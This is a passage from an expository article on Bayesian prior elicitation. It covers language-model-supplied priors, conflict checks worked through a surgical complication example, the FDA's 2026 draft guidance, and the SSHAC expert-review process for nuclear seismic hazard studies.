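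Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite supplied the priors, usually with three answers each. The main comparison covered four regression problems. One used 1,434 New York City house sales from May and June 2026, after the models' training data ended. The others used a well-known diabetes dataset, real California house prices, and a version of the California data with artificial outcomes. For each problem, the researchers drew 100 random training samples of each size and measured the typical prediction error on other cases. The results with 20 training cases were as follows.

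| Problem | Best prior centred on zero | Language model's prior | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York house sales (Gemini) | 1.074 | 1.011 | −5.8% |
| California, artificial outcomes (Claude) | 0.714 | 0.691 | −3.2% |
| Diabetes (Claude) | 0.852 | 0.846 | −0.8% |
| California, real prices (Claude) | 1.726 | 2.162 | +25% |

Only the New York result is a clear gain, and it had disappeared by 100 cases. The two middle results are marginal. The diabetes result also depends heavily on the choice of competitor, since the same prior beats a standard normal one by 13%. The loss on real California prices came from a few extreme houses. Among houses within the range of the training data, the language model's prior had the lowest error, 0.686 against 0.705 for its best competitor. For a user who worries about rare, very large errors, the California result is still a failure.

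Two further problems had yes-or-no outcomes. In the first, on breast cancer, Claude's prior improved the predictions and Gemini's made them worse. The second was a stress test with randomly chosen coefficients, which no one could predict from knowledge of the world. The language model's prior did harm in this test, and using the data to determine the prior's width reduced the harm to about a quarter of what it had been.

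Zou and Liu then fixed a rule for selecting new datasets before retrieving any, so they could not choose favourable ones. On the resulting 18 problems, Gemini's priors clearly helped on six, reducing the error by 1.7% to 7.4%, and hurt on four, increasing it by 8.8% to 57%. The other eight showed little difference. Two of the four failures involved artificial data whose descriptions did not match how the data were generated. An analyst who used such a prior on every problem would therefore reduce the error slightly on some and occasionally increase it by a large amount.

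### Where the benefit comes from

To find the source of the gains, the researchers replaced the feature names with labels such as "feature_1" and removed the descriptions. Claude then always returned a standard normal prior for every coefficient. Gemini's means were zero or close to zero on all 28 problems tested. When the researchers forbade zero as an answer, the signs were right about half the time, as expected from guessing. The benefit therefore comes from the names and what the training text contains about them. The simulated Delphi panels similarly depended on names. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the identities of the AI agents and the tests, the estimates were no longer positively correlated with the truth on two of the three sets of tasks.

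This test cannot distinguish understanding from memory, since removing the names removes the basis for both. The New York sales rule out memorised records, but a language model could still have learnt from older sales that larger homes cost more. Zou and Liu therefore built three problems from known formulas, including the drop in pressure along a pipe, and described the setting without giving the formula. Gemini gave every relevant coefficient the right sign and every irrelevant one a mean of exactly zero, but it got the sizes wrong. Its priors beat a strong empirical Bayes method on two of the three problems with 20 cases, but not with 50. This suggests that a language model can work out which features matter and in which direction, but that its numbers are less reliable.

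### Why twenty answers are no better than one

Averaging many answers helps when their errors differ. Zou and Liu found average correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between the errors of repeated answers, answers to rephrased prompts and answers from the two companies' models. Averaging 20 answers from Gemini left the centre as far from the truth as a single answer, and averaging 60 answers to 20 rephrasings, as AutoElicit would, did not correct the error either. The test with 20 answers used only the smaller model, so it does not show how closely the errors of several leading models would correlate.

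One cause is that the language models give a feature's overall effect instead of its effect with the other features held fixed, as with age and frailty. On the California data, this accounted for 97% of the squared error in the prior's centre. After the researchers removed this component, the correlations between models fell from at least 0.96 to between 0.09 and 0.78. Explicitly asking for the effect with the other features held fixed, and supplying the correlations between features, barely helped.

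Shared errors are most harmful when an analyst treats the answers as independent. Suppose a language model gives the surgeon's prior, Beta(3, 25), 20 times. AutoElicit's mixture would remain Beta(3, 25), and the surgical unit's 4 complications in 20 patients would give the usual posterior mean of 14.6%. A logarithmic pool with unit weights would produce Beta(41, 481), which counts as much as 522 patients. The posterior mean would then be 8.3%, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. If the true rate were 15%, the hospital would have almost ruled it out because the analyst counted one opinion 20 times.

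Zou and Liu saw the same effect with real answers. On the diabetes data, 90% ranges based on one answer contained 76% of the true coefficients. Ranges based on 20 answers, pooled as if they were independent, contained 10%. On the California data with artificial outcomes, the share fell from 42% to zero.

Giving a language model different personas adds little variety. On the ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz found that two personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round, and by only 0.5 points after seeing the mediator's summary. The same persona on two different models still differed by 4.4 points. Using several companies' models is therefore a better way to reveal disagreement. However, Zou and Liu's correlations show that agreement between these models is weak evidence of accuracy.

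### How far to trust the stated uncertainty

A single answer can also be far too confident. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models for 95% intervals on 400 questions about personality, health and jobs. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings, well below the 65% found in tests of human experts. Even at 44%, a normal prior based on these intervals gets about eleven times too much weight.

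More capable models gave better estimates, but letting them reason for longer did not consistently improve the results. In a small trial, access to web search made two of the more accurate models worse. The models also systematically underestimated the answers to one set of American health questions, with a median estimate of 18% compared with a true median of 40%.

Hobor and colleagues corrected the intervals with *conformal prediction*, which uses questions with known answers to measure how far the model tends to miss. For each such question, the analyst divides the distance between the estimate and the truth by the width of the stated interval. The value q that about 95% of these ratios stay below then gives the new interval:

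estimate ± q × (width of the stated interval)

If a model estimates a complication rate of 10% with an interval from 8% to 12%, and q is 2, the corrected interval runs from 2% to 18%. The correction brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 known answers for each model and subject, although the formula guarantees 95% coverage only with at least 19. A hospital that has that many known answers about similar units might do better to build a prior directly from those units.

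The other studies also found unreliable ranges. The plausible ranges from Lorenz and Fritz's simulated experts contained the truth 39% to 80% of the time. In the audit, the stated 95% intervals contained between 10% and 100% of the true coefficients, depending on the problem. Using the stated widths still gave slightly better predictions than using widths set by the data on three of the four main problems, where the centres were reasonably good. It did not do so on the stress test, where the centre was wrong.

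### When to use one, and what an expert should check

The case for using a language model is strongest when data are scarce, no expert is available and the features have clear names in a well-documented field. Even then, the prior should carry modest weight. *OpenEstimate* (2025) tested six leading models and found their priors worth about five observations from the data. If that figure applied to the surgical unit, a prior centred on 10% would give a posterior mean of 18.0%, compared with 14.6% under the surgeon's prior. Newer models may do better, but priors centred on zero take no work to obtain and often predict as well.

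A language model may also have memorised the data that will be used to update its prior. If the hospital had published the results of its first 20 operations, the model's prior might already reflect them, and the update would count those patients twice. A facilitator can leave the unit's own results out of a surgeon's dossier but can't easily remove them from a trained model. An expert should therefore check whether the data, or a report based on them, were public before the model's training ended.

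The expert should next read the feature descriptions exactly as the language model received them, including the units and the meaning of codes such as 0 and 1. In one of Zou and Liu's tests, the columns had meaningless names and the researchers attached the descriptions to the wrong columns. The resulting prior was 53% worse than a standard normal prior.

For each coefficient, the expert should then check the sign, the stated reason, and whether the size describes the feature's effect with the other features held fixed. If the expert and the language model disagree, asking the same language model for more answers will not resolve the disagreement.

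The expert or the statistician should set the prior's width without relying on the language model's confidence. Coefficients for ethnicity, or for features that stand in for it, need particular care because the model's training text may reflect past discrimination. If the data reflect the same discrimination, they will appear to confirm the prior. Capstick and colleagues suggest an uninformative prior for these coefficients.

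## Testing a prior before and after the data arrive

A statistician can put any prior through the same checks, whether it comes from a surgeon, a panel or a language model. Before the data arrive, the statistician simulates data from the prior, works out how many observations the prior is worth and varies it to see how much the results would change. Afterwards, the statistician tests whether the data conflict with the prior and reports the results under alternative priors.

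### Simulating data from the prior

In a *prior predictive check*, a computer draws a value from the prior, generates data from that value and repeats this many times. The expert then checks the simulated data for anything implausible. The surgeon's Beta(3, 25) prior gives an 18% chance of no complications among 20 patients, an 80% chance of three or fewer and a 1% chance of eight or more. If the surgeon remembers several new units with eight complications in their first 20 patients, the prior is too low or too narrow.

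The check is more important in larger models, where priors that look harmless separately can together produce absurd predictions. Suppose the unit's model has 20 yes-or-no features, coded −1 and +1, and each coefficient has a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 1. With one feature, almost every predicted risk lies between 1% and 99%, but with all 20, about 30% fall outside that range.

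Statisticians often make these checks by eye. Vehtari (2026) warns in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* that common plots can mislead when their implicit assumptions do not match the data. For example, a smooth curve drawn through complication counts makes 2.5 complications look possible.

### How many observations a prior is worth

The *effective sample size* of a prior is the number of observations that would carry the same weight, which for the surgeon's prior is 28 patients, against the 20 observed. For priors on a proportion that are not Beta distributions, a simple version uses the mean m and the variance v:

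effective sample size = m(1 − m)/v − 1

The surgeon's prior carries as much information as data from 28 patients, and the anaesthetist's as much as data from 24. The linear pool of the two priors is equivalent to only 13 patients, because the experts' disagreement makes it wider. The logarithmic pool with unit weights, which treats the experts' evidence as separate, is equivalent to 50.

There are several ways to calculate an effective sample size, so the FDA's draft guidance recommends reporting it across the whole plausible range of outcomes and suggests comparing it with the size of the planned trial. The agency advises against measuring a prior's influence by how much it raises the rate of false positives when a drug has no effect, because a company that borrows evidence of a benefit has already assumed that the drug probably has an effect.

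### Varying the prior in advance

Suppose again that the hospital pauses any unit with an estimated complication rate above 20%. After 20 patients, this takes seven complications with the surgeon's prior. With the same prior at half weight, Beta(1.5, 12.5), it takes six, and with the flat prior it takes four. The chance of a pause then depends on the unit's true rate:

| True complication rate | Surgeon's prior | Surgeon's prior at half weight | Flat prior |
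|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 1% | 13% |
| 30% | 39% | 58% | 89% |
| 40% | 75% | 87% | 98% |

With the surgeon's prior, the hospital would almost never pause a unit that is as safe as the surgeon expects, but it would fail to pause most units with a true rate of 30%. The hospital can weigh these two errors before it knows which prior would give the more convenient answer.

More complex models need simulation for this comparison. The FDA distinguishes the *analysis prior*, which a company will apply to the real data, from *design priors*, which supply the true values in simulated trials. The design priors should include pessimistic ones. Harrell's *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design* simulates trials to find how often the conclusion is correct when the reviewer's prior differs from the analysis prior.

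### Testing for conflict

*Prior-data conflict* means that the observed data would be surprising if the prior were right. A common test, which the statistician George Box described in 1980, adds up the prior predictive probabilities of all results at least as extreme as the observed one. For the surgical unit, the probability of y complications in 20 patients is

p(y) = C(20, y) × B(3 + y, 45 − y) / B(3, 25)

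Here C(20, y) is the number of ways to choose y patients from 20, and B is the beta function. The probability of four or more complications is about 0.20, so the actual result does not conflict with the surgeon's prior, even though the observed rate is nearly twice the expected one. Twelve complications would clearly conflict with it, since the probability of twelve or more is about 0.0001.

The *bayprior* package also converts such a probability p into an *S-value*, −log₂ p, which expresses surprise as a number of heads in a row from a fair coin. Seeing four complications is about as surprising as tossing two heads in a row, and seeing twelve is about as surprising as tossing thirteen heads in a row. The package prints five measures of conflict for a single outcome, but agreement among them counts as one piece of evidence because they all depend on the distance between the prior and the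 data relative to their spreads.

Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov proposed a related test in 2006 that adds up the probabilities of all results no more likely than the observed one. As *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) explains, they argued that such a test should depend only on the part of the data that carries information about the unknown quantity, which for the surgical unit is the number of complications. A test based on the longest run of complications would check whether patients' outcomes are independent, and it could fail even if the prior were sound.

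As data accumulate, the result of this test approaches the prior probability of all values that are no more plausible under the prior than the true one, according to *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (2026). For the surgeon's prior, this limit is about 0.08 if the true rate is 20% and 0.005 if it is 30%.

With 20 patients, the test is much less sensitive. At a cut-off of 5%, the hospital would declare a conflict only after seven or more complications, and a unit with a true rate of 25% would reach seven only 21% of the time. No result could show that the surgeon's prior is too pessimistic, because even zero complications would be unsurprising under it.

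### Discounting, mixtures and a spread set by the data

When the prior and the data conflict, either may be wrong. Twelve complications might mean that the surgeon was mistaken, or that someone recorded minor events as serious ones, so the hospital should check its records first. If the records are correct and the prior is left unchanged, the posterior mean is 31.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points. This mean is far from both the surgeon's 10.7% and the observed 60%, and the standard deviation is so small that the posterior almost rules out the observed rate.

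*Discounting* reduces the prior's effective sample size. After twelve complications, the estimate is 39.7% with the prior at half weight and 47.2% at quarter weight. A fixed discount, as in a basic power prior, applies even when the expert is right. The FDA contrasts this *static* approach with *dynamic* methods, which borrow less from the prior the more it disagrees with the data but require the analyst to make more choices.

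One dynamic method is a *robust mixture*, which combines the expert's prior with a vague one:

prior = 0.8 × Beta(3, 25) + 0.2 × Beta(1, 1)

The 0.8 is the hospital's probability that the surgeon's experience applies to this unit. Bayes' rule then updates it:

expert's new share = 0.8 × p₁(y) / (0.8 × p₁(y) + 0.2 × p₀(y))

Here p₁(y) is the probability of the observed count under the surgeon's prior, and p₀(y) is its probability under the flat prior, which is 1/21 for every count. For 4 complications, p₁ is 0.097, and the surgeon's share rises to 0.077/(0.077 + 0.0095), or about 89%. For 12 complications, p₁ is 0.0001, and the share falls to about 0.8%.

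| Complications in 20 | Probability of at least this many under the surgeon's prior | Estimate with the surgeon's prior | Surgeon's share of the mixture | Estimate with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 14.6% | 89% | 15.5% |
| 6 | 0.05 | 18.8% | 70% | 22.7% |
| 8 | 0.009 | 22.9% | 33% | 35.0% |
| 12 | 0.0001 | 31.3% | 0.8% | 58.9% |

The mixture's effective sample size changes with the data. It is about 2 patients at the start, by the formula above. After 20 real patients, it is about 14 if there were four complications and about 1 if there were twelve, calculated by subtracting 20 from the posterior's effective sample size. This is why the FDA considers it important to reassess a dynamic prior's contribution at the end of a trial.

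If the vague part of the prior is too wide, the expert's share can rise even when the data conflict with the expert's prior. Suppose the expert's prior for a treatment effect is Normal(0, 1), and a trial estimates an effect of 4 with a standard error of 1, which is a clear conflict. If the vague part has the same centre and a standard deviation of 10, the expert's share falls from 80% to 36%. If the standard deviation is 1,000, the share rises to 98%, because the vague part then spreads its probability so thinly that the result is even less likely under it than under the expert's prior. Yao and Gelman (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, list the failure of such comparisons under flat or weak priors as one of the gaps in Bayesian theory. The problem is limited for the surgical unit because a complication rate has to lie between 0 and 100%.

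Another dynamic method keeps the expert's centre and lets the data set the prior's spread, by choosing the value that makes the observed data most probable. For one quantity with a normal prior centred on m, and an estimate y with standard error s, the chosen variance is

τ² = (y − m)² − s², or zero if this is negative

If the unit recorded twelve complications, the standard deviation estimated from its data would be 48 percentage points, and the surgeon's opinion would hardly count. With four complications it would be 2.5 points, less than half the surgeon's own 5.7, and with three it would be zero, which would treat the surgeon's opinion as certain. A single quantity therefore provides too little evidence of how far the expert tends to miss, and the method is better suited to models with many coefficients.

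Zou and Liu also tested a strict rule that either accepted or rejected a language model's prior. The rule accepted a harmful prior, whereas a mixture weighted by the evidence kept the relative loss within 7.5% in every external test.

### Reporting results under alternatives

The final check is to report how much the conclusion depends on the prior. After the unit's 4 complications in 20 patients, the alternatives are as follows.

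| Prior | Estimated complication rate | Probability that the true rate exceeds 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's, full weight | 14.6% | 14% |
| Mixture of surgeon's and flat | 15.5% | 19% |
| Surgeon's, half weight | 16.2% | 25% |
| Flat | 22.7% | 59% |
| Anaesthetist's | 22.7% | 65% |

The flat prior provides what Oke calls a reference analysis, one without an informative prior. It raises the estimate above the hospital's 20% threshold only because it pulls the estimate towards 50%. The anaesthetist's prior also raises it above the threshold, but because of a real difference of opinion. A report that gave only the range from 14.6% to 22.7% would hide this distinction.

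The choice of prior has a larger effect when the prior conflicts with the data, and *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* gives this lack of robustness as a reason to test for conflict. After twelve complications, the estimate would be 31.3% with the surgeon's prior and 59.1% with the flat one, a gap of 28 points, compared with 8 points after four complications.

### What the checks cannot catch

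A prior can pass a conflict test by being vague. The flat prior gives twelve or more complications a probability of 43%, so that result would not count against it. The mixture has a related weakness because it compares the surgeon's prior only with a flat one, which is easy to outperform. After four complications, the surgeon's share rises from 80% to 89%, although the observed rate is nearly double the expected one. If the true rate were 20%, the most likely result would be four complications, which would increase the hospital's trust in a prior that is too optimistic.

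The checks also miss errors that the prior and the data share. If surgical units seldom record complications that occur after patients go home, the complication rate the surgeon remembers and the rate in the new unit's records will agree, and both will be too low. The two will also agree if the surgeon saw the results before stating the prior. And if the unit has treated nobody over 80, its data can't conflict with a prior for those patients.

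### The FDA's draft guidance as a worked standard

These gaps are why the source of a prior needs as much scrutiny as its fit to the data. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2026 covers both for trials meant to show that a drug is safe and effective. A Bayesian trial might count as successful if

Pr(d > a | data) > c

where d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit and c is the required probability. If the posterior probability of a benefit is 98%, the probability that the drug does not provide it is 2%. This direct reading is only as good as the prior, so the agency sets out expectations at each stage:

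- **Advance specification.** The company fixes the prior in the trial protocol, and sets the rules for choosing sources before it searches for them. It can help to settle the method of borrowing while the company is still blind to the results it will borrow.
- **Relevance of sources.** The company compares the patients, treatments, outcomes and measurements in each source with those in the new trial, and considers whether medical care has changed since.
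- **Selective evidence.** The company describes every source it used or excluded, with reasons, and includes evidence that casts doubt on the drug.
- **Sceptical priors.** A prior that makes very large benefits unlikely may be appropriate if several closely related drugs have failed, or if the drug can offer only a small improvement.
- **Conflict simulations.** The company simulates trials over a wide range of true effects, including no effect at all in the new patients.
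- **Sensitivity analyses.** The company plans alternative priors in advance and reports the results with different amounts of borrowing.

By these standards, the surgeon would have to list every new unit behind the 10.7%, including the disastrous one, and explain why each resembles this unit. Software can help with the paperwork but not with this judgement. For example, *bayprior* generates a report with a checklist based on the guidance, but the sceptical prior in its demonstration is centred on a response rate of 20%. A sceptical prior should be centred on the null hypothesis, which is 30% in that trial.

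Borrowed data can be more or less relevant to a new trial, as the REBYOTA and children's diabetes cases show. The earlier REBYOTA trial had tested the same product against a placebo. The borrowed diabetes data came from trials of empagliflozin and linagliptin in adults, so the companies used models of the drugs' effects to adjust for the children's measurements at the start of the trial.

Without discounting, adult results can make a trial in children almost pointless. The FDA notes that the adult results would meet the usual criteria for success on their own and would often outweigh the children's results. In many cases, it considers it more reasonable to use a prior centred near the adult benefit but with a wider spread. In comments that Al-Faruque (2026) describes in *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs*, the American Academy of Pediatrics called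 for finer distinctions, arguing that adult data may be relevant for teenagers but less so for younger or smaller children.

Industry groups welcomed the FDA's draft but objected to its burden and scope. PhRMA, which represents drug companies, warned that the documentation requirements could discourage the use of even non-informative priors, which contain little to justify. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization asked the agency not to demand more paperwork for Bayesian trials than for conventional ones, and to clarify when a Bayesian trial must meet the conventional limit on false positives, usually 2.5%. Both groups worried that the draft makes Bayesian methods look like a special tool for rare diseases and children, where the FDA's press release had said they may be especially valuable.

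The objection about paperwork is fair for priors with little influence, since a flat prior needs less justification than one that carries as much weight as data from 28 patients. The objection is weaker for informative priors, because documentation is the main protection against a company choosing only favourable evidence. The FDA's guidance is a non-binding draft marked "Not for implementation", and the agency had not published a final version by early December 2026.

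### Whether priors make results subjective

Critics object that a prior lets the analyst's opinion influence the result, as the gap between 14.6% and 22.7% illustrates. Oke considers this sensitivity a danger and recommends basing an informative prior on published research instead of a single expert's opinion, and using a Bayesian analysis to supplement a conventional one, not replace it. By this standard, the surgeon's prior is poorly supported until someone compares it with the records of the units the surgeon remembers.

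Ji replies that stating prior assumptions as a distribution lets other people debate and test them, whereas conventional trials leave them implicit. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, offer a different defence. They argue that Bayesian statistics involves more than updating beliefs, and that checking and revising models is essential. On this view, Beta(3, 25) is part of a hypothesis that can be tested against data. Under this prior, 12 complications in 20 patients should almost never happen, so if they did, the hospital would have grounds to reject the prior, whatever the surgeon's reputation.

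This second defence has a drawback, because Yao and Gelman argue that checking models, though necessary, destroys the coherence of Bayesian inference. If the hospital replaces the prior after seeing the results, it uses the same data twice, first to choose the new prior and then to update it. A mixture fixed in advance avoids this because Bayes' rule shifts the weight between its parts, but it covers only the alternatives that someone thought to include.

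Both replies are least reassuring when data are scarce, because tests on 20 patients can expose only a very bad prior. The hospital can still require the surgeon to state the prior and the reasons for it before the first operation. An independent review panel could then question whether the prior should carry as much weight as data from 28 patients, without suspecting that the surgeon chose that weight to suit the results.

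## Peer review of the model and its expert inputs

A review panel can find faults that no test on the unit's 20 patients would reveal. Suppose the surgeon's 10.7% is the average complication rate of ten new surgical units, and a reviewer finds two more that averaged 30% but closed early without publishing their results. Including them raises the prior mean to 13.9%. If the prior still counts as 28 patients, the posterior mean rises from 14.6% to 16.5%. The conflict test could not have detected the omission, because four complications in 20 patients are unsurprising under either prior.

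Reviewers can also ask why the hospital used the surgeon's prior rather than the anaesthetist's, why the prior should count as 28 patients instead of 14, and who decided to count only complications within 30 days. The hospital may have good answers, but reviewers won't find them in the data. A detailed procedure for asking such questions comes from nuclear safety, where engineers have to plan for earthquakes that nobody has recorded at the site.

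### Two earthquake studies that disagreed

In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) each estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Both relied on experts because data were limited. Experts within each study disagreed significantly, and the mean results of the two studies also differed significantly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and EPRI then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better way to use experts. The committee blamed the serious discrepancies on how the studies had obtained their inputs, since competent specialists had worked from the same or similar data.

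Its 1997 procedure is known as the SSHAC process, and the current version is the NRC's 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*. The experts usually record their judgements in a *logic tree*. Each node is an open question, such as the largest earthquake a fault can produce, and each branch is a possible answer with a weight. The weights at a node add up to one. A computer calculates the hazard for every combination of branches and weights each result by the product of its branch weights. The tree therefore works like a prior over whole models.

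### What the experts have to represent

The tree should capture the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range covers the upper and lower limits. An interpretation is defensible if its supporters can justify it when challenged. For the surgical unit, expected rates of 10% and 25% might both be defensible, and a narrow distribution around either one would leave out the other.

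The original procedure asked experts to represent the "informed technical community". A National Research Council panel reviewed the procedure and doubted that experts could assess the views of a whole community (National Academies, *Summary and Conclusions*). Some users also took the phrase as an instruction to poll the profession, and the NRC changed the wording in 2012 (Abrahamson and Coppersmith, 2015, *Position on the ENSI late stage review observations of the PRP*).

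The NRC warns against giving a small weight to an indefensible model just to appear inclusive. Suppose the defensible models put the annual chance of severe shaking at 1 in 100,000, and an indefensible one puts it at 1 in 1,000. A weight of only 1% on the indefensible model doubles the mean estimate, to about 1 in 50,000.

The NRC also admits that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the center, body and range, and argues that nobody would need the procedure if such a test existed. Assurance has to come from how faithfully the team followed the steps and from the reviewers' endorsement. That endorsement is evidence of careful work, but a careful team can still be wrong, and observation will not correct the error soon. Designers of nuclear plants typically consider shaking with an annual chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Even at 1 in 10,000, four separate sites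 would together average one such event every 2,500 years.

### Features, levels and roles

Every SSHAC study needs five features:

1. Each participant has a defined role.
2. The team objectively evaluates all relevant data, models and methods.
3. It integrates them into a model that expresses both a best estimate and the uncertainty.
4. It documents the work well enough for an outsider to reproduce the analysis.
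5. Independent reviewers follow the study while it is being made, which is called *participatory peer review*.

The four levels differ in how many people take part and how much they interact.

| Level | Who builds the model | Contact with outside experts | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A team of about two | Little or none | About two |
| 2 | A small team | Individual conversations | Two or more |
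| 3 | Teams of five or more, each producing one logic tree | Workshops | Ideally five |
| 4 | Several experts or small teams, each with its own tree | Workshops | Four to seven |

At Level 4, a facilitator combines the separate trees, often with equal weights. The combined tree can be unwieldy. The one for PEGASOS, a Swiss study of four nuclear sites, had about 10²⁶ combinations of branches. The NRC considers Levels 3 and 4 equally reassuring to a regulator. Cost and effort increase most between Levels 2 and 3, so a sponsor has to decide whether the risk justifies moving to Level 3. By 2018, every US nuclear power plant could draw on a Level 3 study.

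The roles separate advocacy from judgement. A *resource expert* presents data without promoting an interpretation, while a *proponent expert* argues for a particular model. Members of the technical team act as *evaluators*, who weigh all the arguments impartially and build the tree. A team member may argue for their own model as a proponent if everyone knows about the switch and the member then returns to being impartial. According to the NRC, some people in this position have recommended against using their own models. The sponsor pays for the study and may watch the workshops, but does not take part in the technical judgements.

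### Three workshops and a closure letter

Level 3 and 4 studies have at least three workshops. In the first, the team identifies the questions that affect the hazard most, and resource experts present the available data. Any early results should appear only as ratios to a reference case, so that the experts do not anchor on a particular hazard value. In the second workshop, proponents of rival models debate them, and the team's leader makes sure that the views of absent proponents are also considered. The team then builds a preliminary model in smaller working meetings and presents it at the third workshop, along with calculations that show which judgements matter most.

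The review panel starts work much earlier than a journal's reviewers would. It reads the project plan, attends the workshops and sends observers to the working meetings. After each workshop it comments in writing, and the team must reply in writing. Panel members mostly observe the first two workshops but question the team directly at the third. They receive a briefing on the final model before the team writes its report, and then review the draft.

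The panel ends its review with a closure letter stating whether the study followed the procedure, whether the models capture the center, body and range, and whether the documentation is adequate. The panel judges the reasons for the weights but does not set weights itself. For example, if the hospital gave the surgeon and the anaesthetist equal weight, reviewers could reject the justification but could not demand 70% for the anaesthetist.

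### Whether awareness of bias is enough

The NRC states that the most effective way to counter cognitive biases is simply to make experts aware of them and encourage experts to resist them. It attributes this to "studies" without naming any at that point, and it concedes that its short discussion of bias is unlikely to reflect the state of the art.

Research on elicitation gives little support for ranking awareness of bias first among the remedies. In the experiments on overconfidence and misplaced medians, the successful remedies changed the procedure, for example by offering hypothetical bets or automatically stretching the tails of a distribution. Stretching the tails works even if experts do not notice that their ranges are too narrow. A reviewer should therefore not accept a bias briefing as proof that the team dealt with bias, although these experiments do not show that warnings are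 useless.

The SSHAC process includes measures that are more promising than a reminder about bias at the start of a workshop. Evaluators have to defend their judgements, and hiding the absolute hazard early on removes a possible anchor. The NRC also advises teams not to write up their preliminary models in detail, because experts who have put work into a text may be reluctant to change it.

### The Swiss dispute

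PEGASOS, which ran from 2000 to 2004 at Level 4, drew the sharpest published criticism of the process. Klügel (2005) argued in *Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method* that combining logic trees with SSHAC procedures can greatly overestimate the hazard where earthquakes are rare, because nothing limits how much uncertainty accumulates. The preliminary PEGASOS results had failed all the benchmark tests in that review. Ten researchers replied in *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it* (Musson, Toro and colleagues, 2005) that these tests were merely separate hazard calculations, often based on questionable assumptions, and could not validate anything.

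The reply is right that one uncertain calculation cannot validate another. But a few extreme branches can still dominate a mean, as the 1% weight did above. Both sides also had an interest in the outcome. Klügel's *Evaluating the results of a site-specific PSHA* (2016) lists a Swiss nuclear plant as the author's affiliation, and plants benefit from lower hazard estimates. Two of the ten researchers, Coppersmith and Bommer, later co-wrote the NRC's 2018 guidelines.

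The National Research Council panel had raised broader doubts about the original procedure. It praised the careful choice of experts and the facilitated discussions, but found some of the statistics more sophisticated than the data warranted. It had also asked the committee to document how earlier studies had led to its recommendations, but did not receive the details. The panel considered the basic method for describing earthquake sources valid because reviewers had examined earlier projects that used it extensively, which is weaker support than successful predictions would be.

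A second Swiss study, the PEGASOS Refinement Project, shows that participatory review can fail. According to the study's sponsor, swissnuclear (2024), the Swiss nuclear regulator, ENSI, carried out the review with a team of outside experts. The first workshop on earthquake sources took place in September 2008, but in April 2015 ENSI (2015) declared the source model "deficient and not acceptable" and therefore rejected the project's results. It did find the models in two other parts of the project suitable for further use.

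The disagreement was partly technical. A new catalogue had revised the sizes of past earthquakes, and the reviewers wanted the old and new catalogues to appear as alternative branches. Abrahamson and Coppersmith, who wrote the project leaders' response, argued that the new catalogue was a correction of the old one, not a rival hypothesis. The reviewers also objected that different teams' estimates of the largest possible earthquake sometimes barely overlapped. The project leaders answered that the procedure requires each team to justify its estimate but not to agree with the others.

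The leaders also complained that the reviewers had not followed the work continually, had offered their own technical opinions and had called for a third workshop that had already taken place. They gave this account after the regulator had just rejected their work. If it is accurate, the review was largely of a finished report, although it was called participatory.

As further support, the leaders pointed out that their results were close to those of a separate model from the Swiss Seismological Service. ENSI then put the Service's source model into the project's calculation, and the combined result was higher than either original. The original results were therefore close because differences between the models offset each other, and the choice of source model did matter. In May 2016, ENSI ordered the use of the higher results.

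### Early review and independence

The NRC requires participatory review at every level because a serious omission found at the end could mean repeating almost the whole study. In the surgical example, a reviewer who learns of the two closed units before the surgeon states a prior can have them added to the dossier in an afternoon. If the reviewer learns of them after the hospital has acted on the prediction, the surgeon has to state the prior again, already knowing the results for the 20 patients.

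Reviewers who have watched a team work for years, and seen it adopt their suggestions, may find it hard to condemn the result. Earthquake specialists are also a small community, and the NRC expects many reviewers to know the people they review. The sponsor appoints the project manager, who picks the panel's chair, and those two choose the other members. The NRC's safeguards are disclosure of conflicts of interest, written comments and replies, and a rule that reviewers may not take part in the technical assessments. None of these safeguards requires someone outside the project to choose the reviewers.

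A regulator's separate review of the final report adds a check by people who did not help shape it. In the United States, regulators normally attend SSHAC workshops as observers and can still reject a study that its review panel has endorsed. In the Swiss case, ENSI both served as the participatory reviewer and decided whether to accept the results, so the project had no separate panel to detect the dispute early.

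A model that changes regularly needs review for as long as people use it. The USGS's *National Seismic Hazard Model Project Steering Committee* describes a panel of nine specialists who critique each update of the US national earthquake model. The project's chief selects them for renewable three-year terms, which limits their independence, but the public can also comment on drafts. A hospital that retrains a machine learning model on new patients could use the same arrangement, because approving one version does not show that the next is sound.

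### How reliable reviewers are

Most research on peer review concerns scientific journals, and its findings are discouraging. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* (Marcoci, Vercammen and colleagues, 2022) cites studies in which reviewers overlooked errors in methods and statistics, favoured familiar topics and undervalued results that contradicted their beliefs. In one of these studies, reviewers agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Two reviewers who each rejected half of all papers at random would agree on about half of them, so 55% agreement would show little shared judgement.

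Disagreement can be useful if reviewers notice different things. Suppose each reviewer has a one-in-three chance of spotting a certain flaw. Five reviewers whose chances are independent would all miss it 13% of the time. If they always miss the same flaws, they would all miss it 67% of the time. A panel for the surgical unit should therefore include people with different training, such as a statistician, a nurse and a surgeon from another hospital.

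A SSHAC panel may do better than a journal's reviewers because it has more time and can question the team, but studies of journal review can't show whether it does.

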